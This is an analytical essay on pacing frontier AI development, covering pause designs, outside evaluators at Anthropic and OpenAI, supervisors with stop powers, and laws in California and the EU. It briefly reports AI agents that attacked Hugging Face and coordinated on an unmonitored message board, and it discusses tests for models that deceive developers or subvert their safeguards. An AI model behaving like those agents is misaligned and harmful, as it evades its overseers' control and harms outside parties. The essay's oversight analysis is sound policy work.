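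| Moving compute away from capability research | Research with the remaining compute | Compute that the company can move back |
| A limit on research into training methods | Use of existing methods, and purchases of chips | Mainly chips |
| A delay before new models may help with research | Training, and research with older models | Finished models waiting for use |

Larsen and colleagues support Pachocki's proposal for a common limit on pretraining loss, but consider it weaker than the alternatives. They find it plausible that existing pretrained models are good enough for reinforcement learning alone to produce an AI that matches the best human researchers. That AI could then build more capable systems without breaking the limit. They would like the limit much better if it also restricted research on pretraining methods, since that would prevent most of the overhang.

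**Compute.** The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests requiring companies to spend at least 70% of their compute on serving outside customers and 25% on safety research, leaving at most 5% for improving capabilities. Companies would have to publish the code and results of their safety research, with some exceptions. This would discourage them from disguising capability research as safety work, because competitors could use the discoveries. Raising the customers' share to 100% would amount to a full pause while letting companies earn money.

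**Limiting research on methods** addresses the source of the overhang most directly, but it is hard to enforce. Researchers can have ideas without a data centre, and Westover and Sheffield's difficulty in defining capability research applies fully here.

One form of deployment delay would bar developers from using a model for AI research until nine months after it finished training. This would slow progress little at first and more as AI takes over the research, whereas most of the slowdown from a fixed limit on compute would come at lower levels of capability. The AI Futures Project thinks extra time is more valuable later, because the risks are greater then and more capable AI can help with safety research. A delay would also give the public access to models before they help build their successors. But auditors would have to judge whether a given use of a model counted as AI research.

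The limits can also be combined so that one closes a loophole in another. For example, a company under a limit on loss could put its spare compute into reinforcement learning, unless it also had to use that compute to serve customers.

### Can a pause make things worse?

In the table row where 90% of progress continues, the company reaches the danger level after 8.6 months instead of 8. It spends six of those months with models at 100, then jumps straight to 255. Without the limit, it would have climbed from 100 to 255 over 5.4 months, and its staff could have studied every model along the way. The limit therefore gives safety researchers six months with an old model instead of 5.4 months with steadily improving ones, which is worse if they learn much more from newer models.

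The exchange gets worse if the company also accumulates chips. If those chips let it double capability every three months once the limit ends, it would climb from 255 to 400 in just under two months, and the remaining delay would vanish. Someone could also steal or leak the unused methods during the pause, and a rival who ignored the limit could use them at once.

Larsen and colleagues reply that overhang makes a limit harmful only if faster progress later does more damage than the extra time does good. Some safety work depends mostly on how much time passes, however good the latest model is. A company needs months to secure its data centres and train new security staff, and a government needs at least as long to write rules. The limit is also certain to provide extra time early on, but the fast catch-up may never come, because the limit may last or companies may lift it gradually. In the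 example where half of progress continues, the company could go from 100 to 130 and then to 169, with a full round of tests after each step.

The reply is convincing for limits that slow research, but much less so for limits that only hide its results. If 90% of progress continues during a pause, the pause gains 18 days, and an error in any of the assumptions could eliminate that gain. If half continues, it gains three months, enough for at least one more round of testing and repairs.

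### One company's brake

A pause by the leading company, like a staged release, delays progress at the frontier only until a rival catches up. A company with a six-week lead can therefore delay it by at most six weeks on its own.

A reader of StanislavKrym's post illustrates why even a worried company might refuse to stop alone. Suppose its leaders think things have about an 80% chance of going well if they develop powerful AI quickly, and only 60% if someone else does. Stopping alone then looks worse to them than continuing, even though continuing carries an enormous 20% chance of disaster. The weakness of this reasoning is that every company's leaders can believe the outcome would be better if they developed the AI themselves, and they cannot all be right.

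Mowshowitz (2026) makes a related criticism in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Anthropic hopes to lead the field and so draw other companies towards better safety practices. But its lead also pushes them to move faster, and Mowshowitz thinks even the best current practices are woefully inadequate. Amodei acknowledges the tension and argues that Anthropic's record justifies the strategy.

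A leader's slowdown can slow its followers if they depend on its work. Chinese companies train models partly on the outputs of American ones, and the AI Futures Project expects that they would have less to copy or steal if American progress slowed. For example, if the United States were nine months ahead and stopped, China would catch up in nine months at full speed, but would need eighteen if its pace fell by half without new American models to copy.

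### Conditional and joint pauses

A conditional pause can depend on a danger, on other companies' behaviour, or on both. OpenAI's September halt depended only on its own safeguards. A joint pause is usually a promise by each company to stop if the others do. This removes the fear of falling behind, but each company must verify that the others have stopped.

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a pause, because each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They did not ask for an immediate pause. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) in September that Anthropic's first changes were a good start, but the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions.

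On 30 November, the same day as Amodei's second essay, OpenAI made its own proposal for shared limits in *People must remain in control of the future*, where Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argue for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes the plan as an agreement between laboratories that would require safeguards before each step up in capability. Agreement will be hard to reach. According to The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem*, Altman had described to employees three different proposals that the industry was discussing.

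Amodei and Lifland disagree about how long a pause would have to last. Amodei says the American lead over China is rarely more than six to twelve months, and he seems to think that careful work in roughly that time can make the risks very small. Lifland thinks making them that small would take many years, so no slowdown by American companies alone could be long enough. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. Under his plan, if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing their lead.

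This plan depends on governments that have shown little interest in it. Condon reports that in September Donald Trump agreed with Xi Jinping to share information on AI dangers, but later told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai were suspicious of Anthropic's idea of a pause, which they saw as part of the company's effort to position itself in defence and public policy. They read the proposed pause as conditional, collective and subject to verification, and concluded that it could work only if both the United States and China took part.

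### The pause on gain-of-function research

American virologists worked under a government pause on gain-of-function research from 2014 to 2017. Such research gives an organism new or stronger abilities. Its most disputed form makes viruses deadlier or more contagious to learn how a pandemic might begin. In 2011 two teams showed they had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. Leading flu researchers agreed in January 2012 to stop such experiments for 60 days, but the halt lasted a year.

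Three accidents at government laboratories came to light in the summer of 2014. Dozens of staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) may have been exposed to live anthrax. The CDC had sent another laboratory a mild flu virus contaminated with H5N1, and its flu laboratory knew this for more than six weeks before the agency's leaders did. Workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storage room near Washington. None of these accidents involved an enhanced virus, but they made it harder to believe that laboratories could handle one safely.

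On 17 October 2014, the White House stopped new federal funding for research that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more contagious among them through the air. It asked researchers who already had funding for such work to stop voluntarily. Studies of naturally occurring viruses could continue unless the experiments were likely to enhance them. Agencies could exempt work urgently needed for public health or national security. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) halted 21 projects and later exempted 10 of them.

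The words "reasonably be expected" made the pause's scope depend on a forecast. In 2016 NIH decided that the pause did not cover experiments on bat coronaviruses by EcoHealth Alliance, a nonprofit that worked with a laboratory in Wuhan, because NIH did not expect the altered viruses to become more dangerous. As a precaution, it required EcoHealth to stop and report at once if an altered virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. In 2021 NIH said that EcoHealth had failed to report promptly that mice infected with one altered virus became sicker than those infected with the original. EcoHealth disputed this. NIH also said that the viruses were too different from the one behind COVID-19 to have caused the pandemic.

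The government used the pause to commission a study of risks and benefits and to ask an advisory board for recommendations. The board delivered them in May 2016, after 19 months. Officials took another 19 months to turn the recommendations into rules, and NIH lifted the pause on 19 December 2017. From then on, a committee had to review proposals likely to create an enhanced pandemic virus before the health department could fund them.

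The committee reviewed only three projects in its first years. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office found that the rules still did not explain what "reasonably anticipated" meant. In May 2025 a new executive order again suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. Unlike many pauses, the first one produced a permanent review process, but it did not settle the hardest question of definition.

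A funding pause would have little force against AI companies, which pay for their own research. The virology pause also did not bind privately funded researchers or those working abroad without American money. Overhang was probably a smaller problem than it would be in AI, because pausing virus experiments does not cause chips and unused training methods to accumulate. The more useful warning is how long the pause lasted. It was meant to end when the government had a new policy, but the government had no deadline for writing one, and half of the 38 months passed after the experts had given their advice. If AI models double in capability every four months, they double more than nine times in 38 months.

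## Outside supervisors and the law

Governments can't put much pressure on AI companies by withholding research funding, because they provide little of it. The companies run most of their own tests, set their own thresholds and decide for themselves whether to stop. A feedback loop is weak when the same company measures the risks, chooses the response and carries it out, even if everyone involved is honest.

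Measuring a model takes many small judgements, such as which tasks to count and which runs to discard. Suppose that ten of these judgements each lower the estimated capability by 7%, which reduces it to 0.93^10, or about 48%, of the true value. For the example company, whose models double in capability every four months, that adds a little over four months of lag. Random errors would partly cancel out, but these all lower the estimate, because the people making the judgements would rather continue development. Such choices can change an estimate considerably. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that one of METR's estimates of Anthropic's acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the choice of analysis.

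Outside reviewers have already found Anthropic sounding more certain than its evidence allowed. METR wrote that, from the company's February 2026 risk report alone, it would probably have disagreed that the risk from automated research was very low. In August, Anthropic stated publicly that the speedup was below twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that this statement was also firmer than the private version METR read. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The public statement was defensible, because Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but it left out the doubt.

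### What an outsider needs

An outsider needs access, independent pay, the right to publish and the power to stop something.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) cites the Hugging Face incident as a reason to give evaluators access well before release. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, and nobody can test these procedures from outside. METR reports that one of its employees spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

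Who pays a supervisor matters because a company that pays its critics can stop paying them. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the energy company Enron, which paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen millions. Arthur Andersen signed off on Enron's books until both firms collapsed. They also cite NASA, which has a separate team check any software that could endanger astronauts. Because technical independence alone is not enough, that team also has its own managers and budget.

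Outside supervisors who have the right to publish can make a warning public even when executives might prefer to ignore it. But publishing works only indirectly, by persuading customers, investors or legislators to put pressure on the company, and that can take months. A supervisor with the power to stop a training run can act without waiting for that pressure.

### Evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

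Anthropic announced on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic gives them equipment and workspace. Anthropic also works with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially.

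OpenAI followed on 16 November with OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers four organisations:

- **Apollo Research** has six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models try to subvert the safeguards on themselves or their successors.
- **METR** is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far.
- **Transluce**, a nonprofit research laboratory, has six weeks from early December to review some of OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour.
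- **Goodfire**, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks, is helping to monitor and debug training.

| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like | Selected models, records and staff, agreed separately with each assessor |
| Pay | None from Anthropic, apart from free use of its models | None for Transluce, apart from computing, equipment and workspace |
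| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require some redactions | Assessors write their own reports, and OpenAI can ask for redactions |
| Power to stop | None announced | None announced |

Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to that. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides on each request for more access, though Transluce can report what OpenAI refused. In MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships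 over time.

The rules on conversations could matter a great deal. Suppose a member of the OpenAI team that saw the agents' message board in May had mentioned it to an Apollo evaluator. If the employee was not on the approved list, Apollo would have had to involve OpenAI before discussing it in any depth. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo could have published the information only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently. Even so, a question from Apollo might have alerted someone senior to the message board.

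Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, such as those that ran the agents in the summer incident. However, it will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

OpenAI's narrow assignments suit checking particular claims, but they are less suited to finding a problem that nobody thought to put in the agreement. METR can, however, choose its own priorities within the training run it is examining. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors but thinks the programme falls short of Altman's promise. He thinks Goodfire's part, which is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, looks a lot like contract work.

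Access is also of little use to evaluators who lack skill. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too.

### The evidence Anthropic redacted

METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic, published on 5 November, shows what an outside reviewer can achieve with deep access but no other powers. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny. They saw internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and forecasts for a future model. METR published the report a week after this work ended, which made it far more timely than most outside reviews.

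Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk, but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious reason, because a detailed account of how Anthropic had sped up its research would help competitors do the same, which is the opposite of pacing. But a company could give the same reason for withholding evidence that was merely embarrassing or commercially valuable, and readers cannot tell which kind is missing.

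METR had negotiated the right to say when Anthropic redacted something and whether a finding depended on it. Its report includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. Readers therefore know roughly how much is missing, but must trust METR about what it showed. According to Mowshowitz, the missing material includes METR's analysis of bottlenecks that might slow further acceleration, which is what a government would most want to know before deciding how urgently to act. He suggests that Congress subpoena the full report.

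In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) had warned in September against relying on such opaque judgement. She works at METR but was giving a personal view. Auditors normally check a company's claims against settled standards, but research on how people might lose control of AI has no such standards yet. If the evidence stays secret, other researchers can't find mistakes in it or use it to develop standards.

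Bank supervision is also secretive. American banks may not publish their supervisors' confidential findings, which the public rarely sees. Secrecy does less harm in banking because the supervisors who read the evidence can act on it. METR's only power is to publish, so each redaction weakens it. Sending the unredacted evidence to a government body with legal powers would protect Anthropic's secrets and let that body act on the evidence. OpenAI's board committee can act, but it is part of the organisation under review.

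### A supervisor with authority to stop

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose turning the evaluator into a supervisor. Every participating laboratory would pay into a common fund, and an independent body would use it to place a team in each one. A concern would go first to a named senior person, then to the laboratory's board, then to the independent body, with a time limit at each step. At the end of this path, someone who does not report to the chief executive could halt any action on a short published list:

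- starting a training run above a set amount of compute;
- releasing a model above a set level of capability;
- letting autonomous agents work outside a sandbox, an environment meant to contain them.

The arrangement could begin as a contract, without new legislation. American banking offers a precedent. Before the United States had a central bank, New York's banks ran a clearing house that examined its members when rumours spread, published its findings, and suspended or expelled members that failed. Government supervision came later. Rosenbacke and colleagues think a contract for AI would also eventually need legislation to back it.

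The path has to be quick. If each of its three steps takes two weeks, the stop comes after six weeks. In that time, capability grows by a factor of 1.3 if it doubles every four months, and by 1.6 if it doubles every two. Six weeks is far too slow for agents that are already running, since the ones that attacked Hugging Face needed less than three days. For the third item on the list, it would be better to stop for a few days first and hold the argument during the stop.

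A contract is also weak if the penalty for breaking it is small. A laboratory that thinks it is about to win the race might ignore the required stop and pay damages, or withdraw from the contract beforehand. The clearing house could hurt a bank by expelling it, because a bank depends on other banks to clear its payments. An AI company doesn't need such a service from its competitors, so expulsion would mainly hurt its reputation.

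Another question is how much evidence a stop should require. Supervisors will tend to order too many stops if they are blamed for disasters but not for delays, and too few if they hope for a job at the laboratory or depend on its goodwill for information. Rosenbacke and colleagues expect a company to weaken the arrangement by adding exceptions, or by writing the list of triggers so that it never applies. They suggest asking who can fire the supervisor and who pays the supervisor's pension. They also admit that a supervisor has no point at which to intervene once a model's weights are public.

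### What the law requires

A statute can also be read as a feedback loop, defined by what a company must report, how soon and to whom, and what the recipient can then do. California and the European Union have the most relevant laws in force. The EU's AI Act sets general duties, and its voluntary Code of Practice details one way to meet them.

| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
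|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| New models | A public report at or before release | Notice within two weeks of reaching the compute threshold, and a risk report under the Code |
| Serious incidents | Within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | Under the Code, within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
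| Main recipient | The state's Office of Emergency Services | The European Commission's AI Office |
| What the authorities can do | Sue for up to $1 million per violation | Demand documents, test the model, require safeguards, restrict or withdraw the model, and impose fines |

California's law requires large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. They must also give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns. But the law gives the state no power to halt training or release. The largest fine for a single violation is about what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

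The European Commission has much stronger powers than California. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and have a model taken off the market. But its rules mainly concern models offered in Europe, so it has less power over one that never leaves the laboratory. California can learn about such a model but cannot stop it.

The reporting deadlines start when the company becomes aware of an incident. OpenAI reached that point about 54 days after its staff first saw the agents' message board. A report would have been due about 59 days after that first observation under the Code's five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches, and about 69 days after it under California's 15-day limit. A stricter deadline would therefore have removed only a small part of the delay.

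It is unclear whether California's law would even have required a report. The law lists four kinds of critical incident, most of which involve death, injury or a catastrophe that has already begun. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could argue about every part of that definition. A law meant to catch near misses would need a lower threshold for reporting.

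Three proposals in Congress would go further. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) in Transformer, a publication about AI policy. They would also leave stronger state laws in place. None had become law as of 4 December.

| Proposal | Main difference |
|---|---|
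| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft) | Puts government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties, and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

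The SAFE AI Act comes closest to a complete feedback loop, with its own monitoring inside the companies and a way to act on the pace of development. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start. In that time, capability would grow about 23-fold if it doubles every four months, and about 500-fold if it doubles every two. Congress could shorten the wait by starting with the evaluators, who need less preparation than a new system of standards.

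A government that wants to enforce a stop also has to know where the chips are. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues that restraining training is much easier than restraining use. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, which are hard to hide, while a small cluster can run the finished model. This advantage gradually shrinks as better training methods let smaller clusters produce dangerous models. Barnett therefore wants governments to start tracking chips now, even if they do not currently intend to stop anyone.

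### Deadlines without staff

A common objection to approval laws is that a review with a deadline constrains companies only if the agency has enough staff to finish it in time. Suppose that companies submit four models a month, that each review occupies three specialists for a month, and that the agency has nine specialists. The agency completes three reviews a month, so the queue grows by one each month. After six months, a new submission waits two months before its review starts. If the legal deadline is 60 days, every later model reaches the deadline unreviewed.

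If a model is approved automatically when the agency misses its two-month review deadline, the law only delays the release. If the model is refused automatically, safe models are held up along with dangerous ones, and companies and their customers press the agency to work faster and check less. Shorter reviews for models that differ little from their predecessors would help, although small differences can add up over several releases.

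METR's work at Anthropic took two and a half people about a quarter of a year and covered one question. Repeating that every quarter at five companies would occupy twelve or thirteen people permanently, without covering biology, hacking or security. The agency would recruit them from the same small pool as the companies, which can pay far more.

Drug regulation shows that more funding can make reviews much faster. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and in return the agency has accepted target dates for its decisions. But *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems than drugs approved at other times. The FDA disputed some of the data. If the finding is right, reviewers under time pressure sometimes approve drugs they would otherwise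 have questioned.

### Two banks that failed under supervision

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups, had supervisors with legal powers and full access. Its assets tripled from $71 billion to $211 billion between the end of 2019 and the end of 2021, doubling about every fifteen months. Although this growth was slow by the standards of AI, the Federal Reserve did not keep up with it.

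In its *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), the Federal Reserve found that its supervisors had not fully appreciated the bank's weaknesses as it grew and, when they did find problems, had not made sure the bank fixed them quickly enough. A team for large banks took over in February 2021 but issued its first ratings only in August 2022, when the bank's assets were almost double their level at the end of 2020. The supervisors then began to draft an agreement requiring improvements, but it was still not in force nearly seven months later. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks.

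The bank had also distorted its own risk monitoring. When its models showed too much exposure to changes in interest rates, managers changed the models' assumptions instead of reducing the risk. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew more than $40 billion, and they were expected to withdraw another $100 billion the next day. Regulators closed the bank on the morning of 10 March.

Credit Suisse, a much larger bank, collapsed the same month, although FINMA, the Swiss supervisor, had monitored it closely. According to its own report, *Lessons Learned from the CS Crisis* (2023), FINMA conducted 108 on-site reviews between 2018 and 2022 and issued 382 demands for action, 113 of which it rated high or critical. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that the authority used many of its powers but never the strongest one, and that the bank collapsed over a weekend.

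FINMA could not easily use its strongest powers, because taking away the licence of a bank of that size could have set off the crisis it wanted to prevent. It lacked some of the milder powers that might have worked earlier, and has since asked for the right to impose fines and for a regime that holds named managers responsible. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry still criticised FINMA for having granted the bank relief from capital rules.

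An outside supervisor whose only power was to shut down an AI laboratory would find it hard to act without conclusive evidence, especially once hospitals and governments depended on the laboratory's models. Smaller powers, such as halting one training run or removing one agent's internet access, are easier to use when evidence is incomplete. Using them also gives the supervisor practice, which makes a larger stop easier to order.

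### Delegated certification of the Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA, the US aviation regulator, has long delegated much of its certification work to employees of aircraft makers, because the makers have more engineers and know their designs better. At Boeing, about 1,500 employees did this work while Boeing paid their salaries, and an FAA office of just over 40 people oversaw them.

The 737 MAX had new software that could automatically push the aircraft's nose down, relying on one sensor at a time. During development, Boeing increased how far the software could move the tail surface in each movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2020 that FAA flight-test staff knew of the change but key certification engineers did not. In a 2016 Boeing survey cited by a congressional investigation, 39% of the delegated employees who answered said they had perceived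 undue pressure.

In October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered flight-control software on a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX, and the plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA then estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. It had the power to ground the aircraft, but it sent pilots instructions and let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair. Less than five months later, an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in a similar way, killing another 157 people.

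Flying became extremely safe during decades in which manufacturers did much of the checking, so the case for delegation is stronger than these crashes suggest. Delegation worked less well when the product was changing under commercial pressure and the regulator lost track of the changes. Those conditions are normal in AI development. Congress later gave the FAA more say over who does delegated work.

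The FAA has also used a milder power. After a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight in January 2024, it capped Boeing's production of the aircraft at 38 a month and sent more inspectors into the factories. It raised the cap to 42 in October 2025. This is a rare example of a regulator limiting one company's production and then easing the limit after checking its work.

### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

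The Nuclear Regulatory Commission began posting its own inspectors at American reactors in 1978 and expanded the programme after Three Mile Island. A typical plant has at least two. They can go almost anywhere on the site without an escort, attend meetings and read maintenance records. The commission publishes their reports. Inspectors move to another site after at most seven years, so that they don't grow too close to the people they watch.

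Plant owners cover most of the commission's budget through fees. Unlike a company that hires an auditor, they are required by law to pay, and they cannot choose their inspectors or stop paying after a bad report. A similar fee on AI companies would achieve much of what Rosenbacke and colleagues want from a common fund, without requiring the companies' consent.

The commission also uses its power to stop plants from operating. On 31 March 1987 it ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty, although there had been no accident. The first of the plant's two reactors restarted about two years later, under new management.

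Resident inspectors can still miss problems. In 2001 the commission worried that parts of the reactor at Davis-Besse, the plant with the stuck valve in 1977, might be cracking. Staff drafted an order to shut it down for inspection by the end of the year. The owner wanted to wait for a refuelling stop planned for March, and the commission agreed to let the plant run until mid-February. Workers then found that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. The Government Accountability Office concluded in 2004 that the commission should have found the corrosion, and that its inspections had given it an inaccurate picture of the plant.

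An inspector at a nuclear reactor checks the plant against its licence and thousands of pages of technical rules. Nobody can yet write equivalent rules for an AI model's intentions, but a resident inspector at an AI company could already check many simpler facts, such as whether the filters are running, whether monitors cover every agent, and whether someone answered last night's alert within half an hour. Checking the filters could have revealed Anthropic's eleven-month gap much sooner, without any advance in alignment science.
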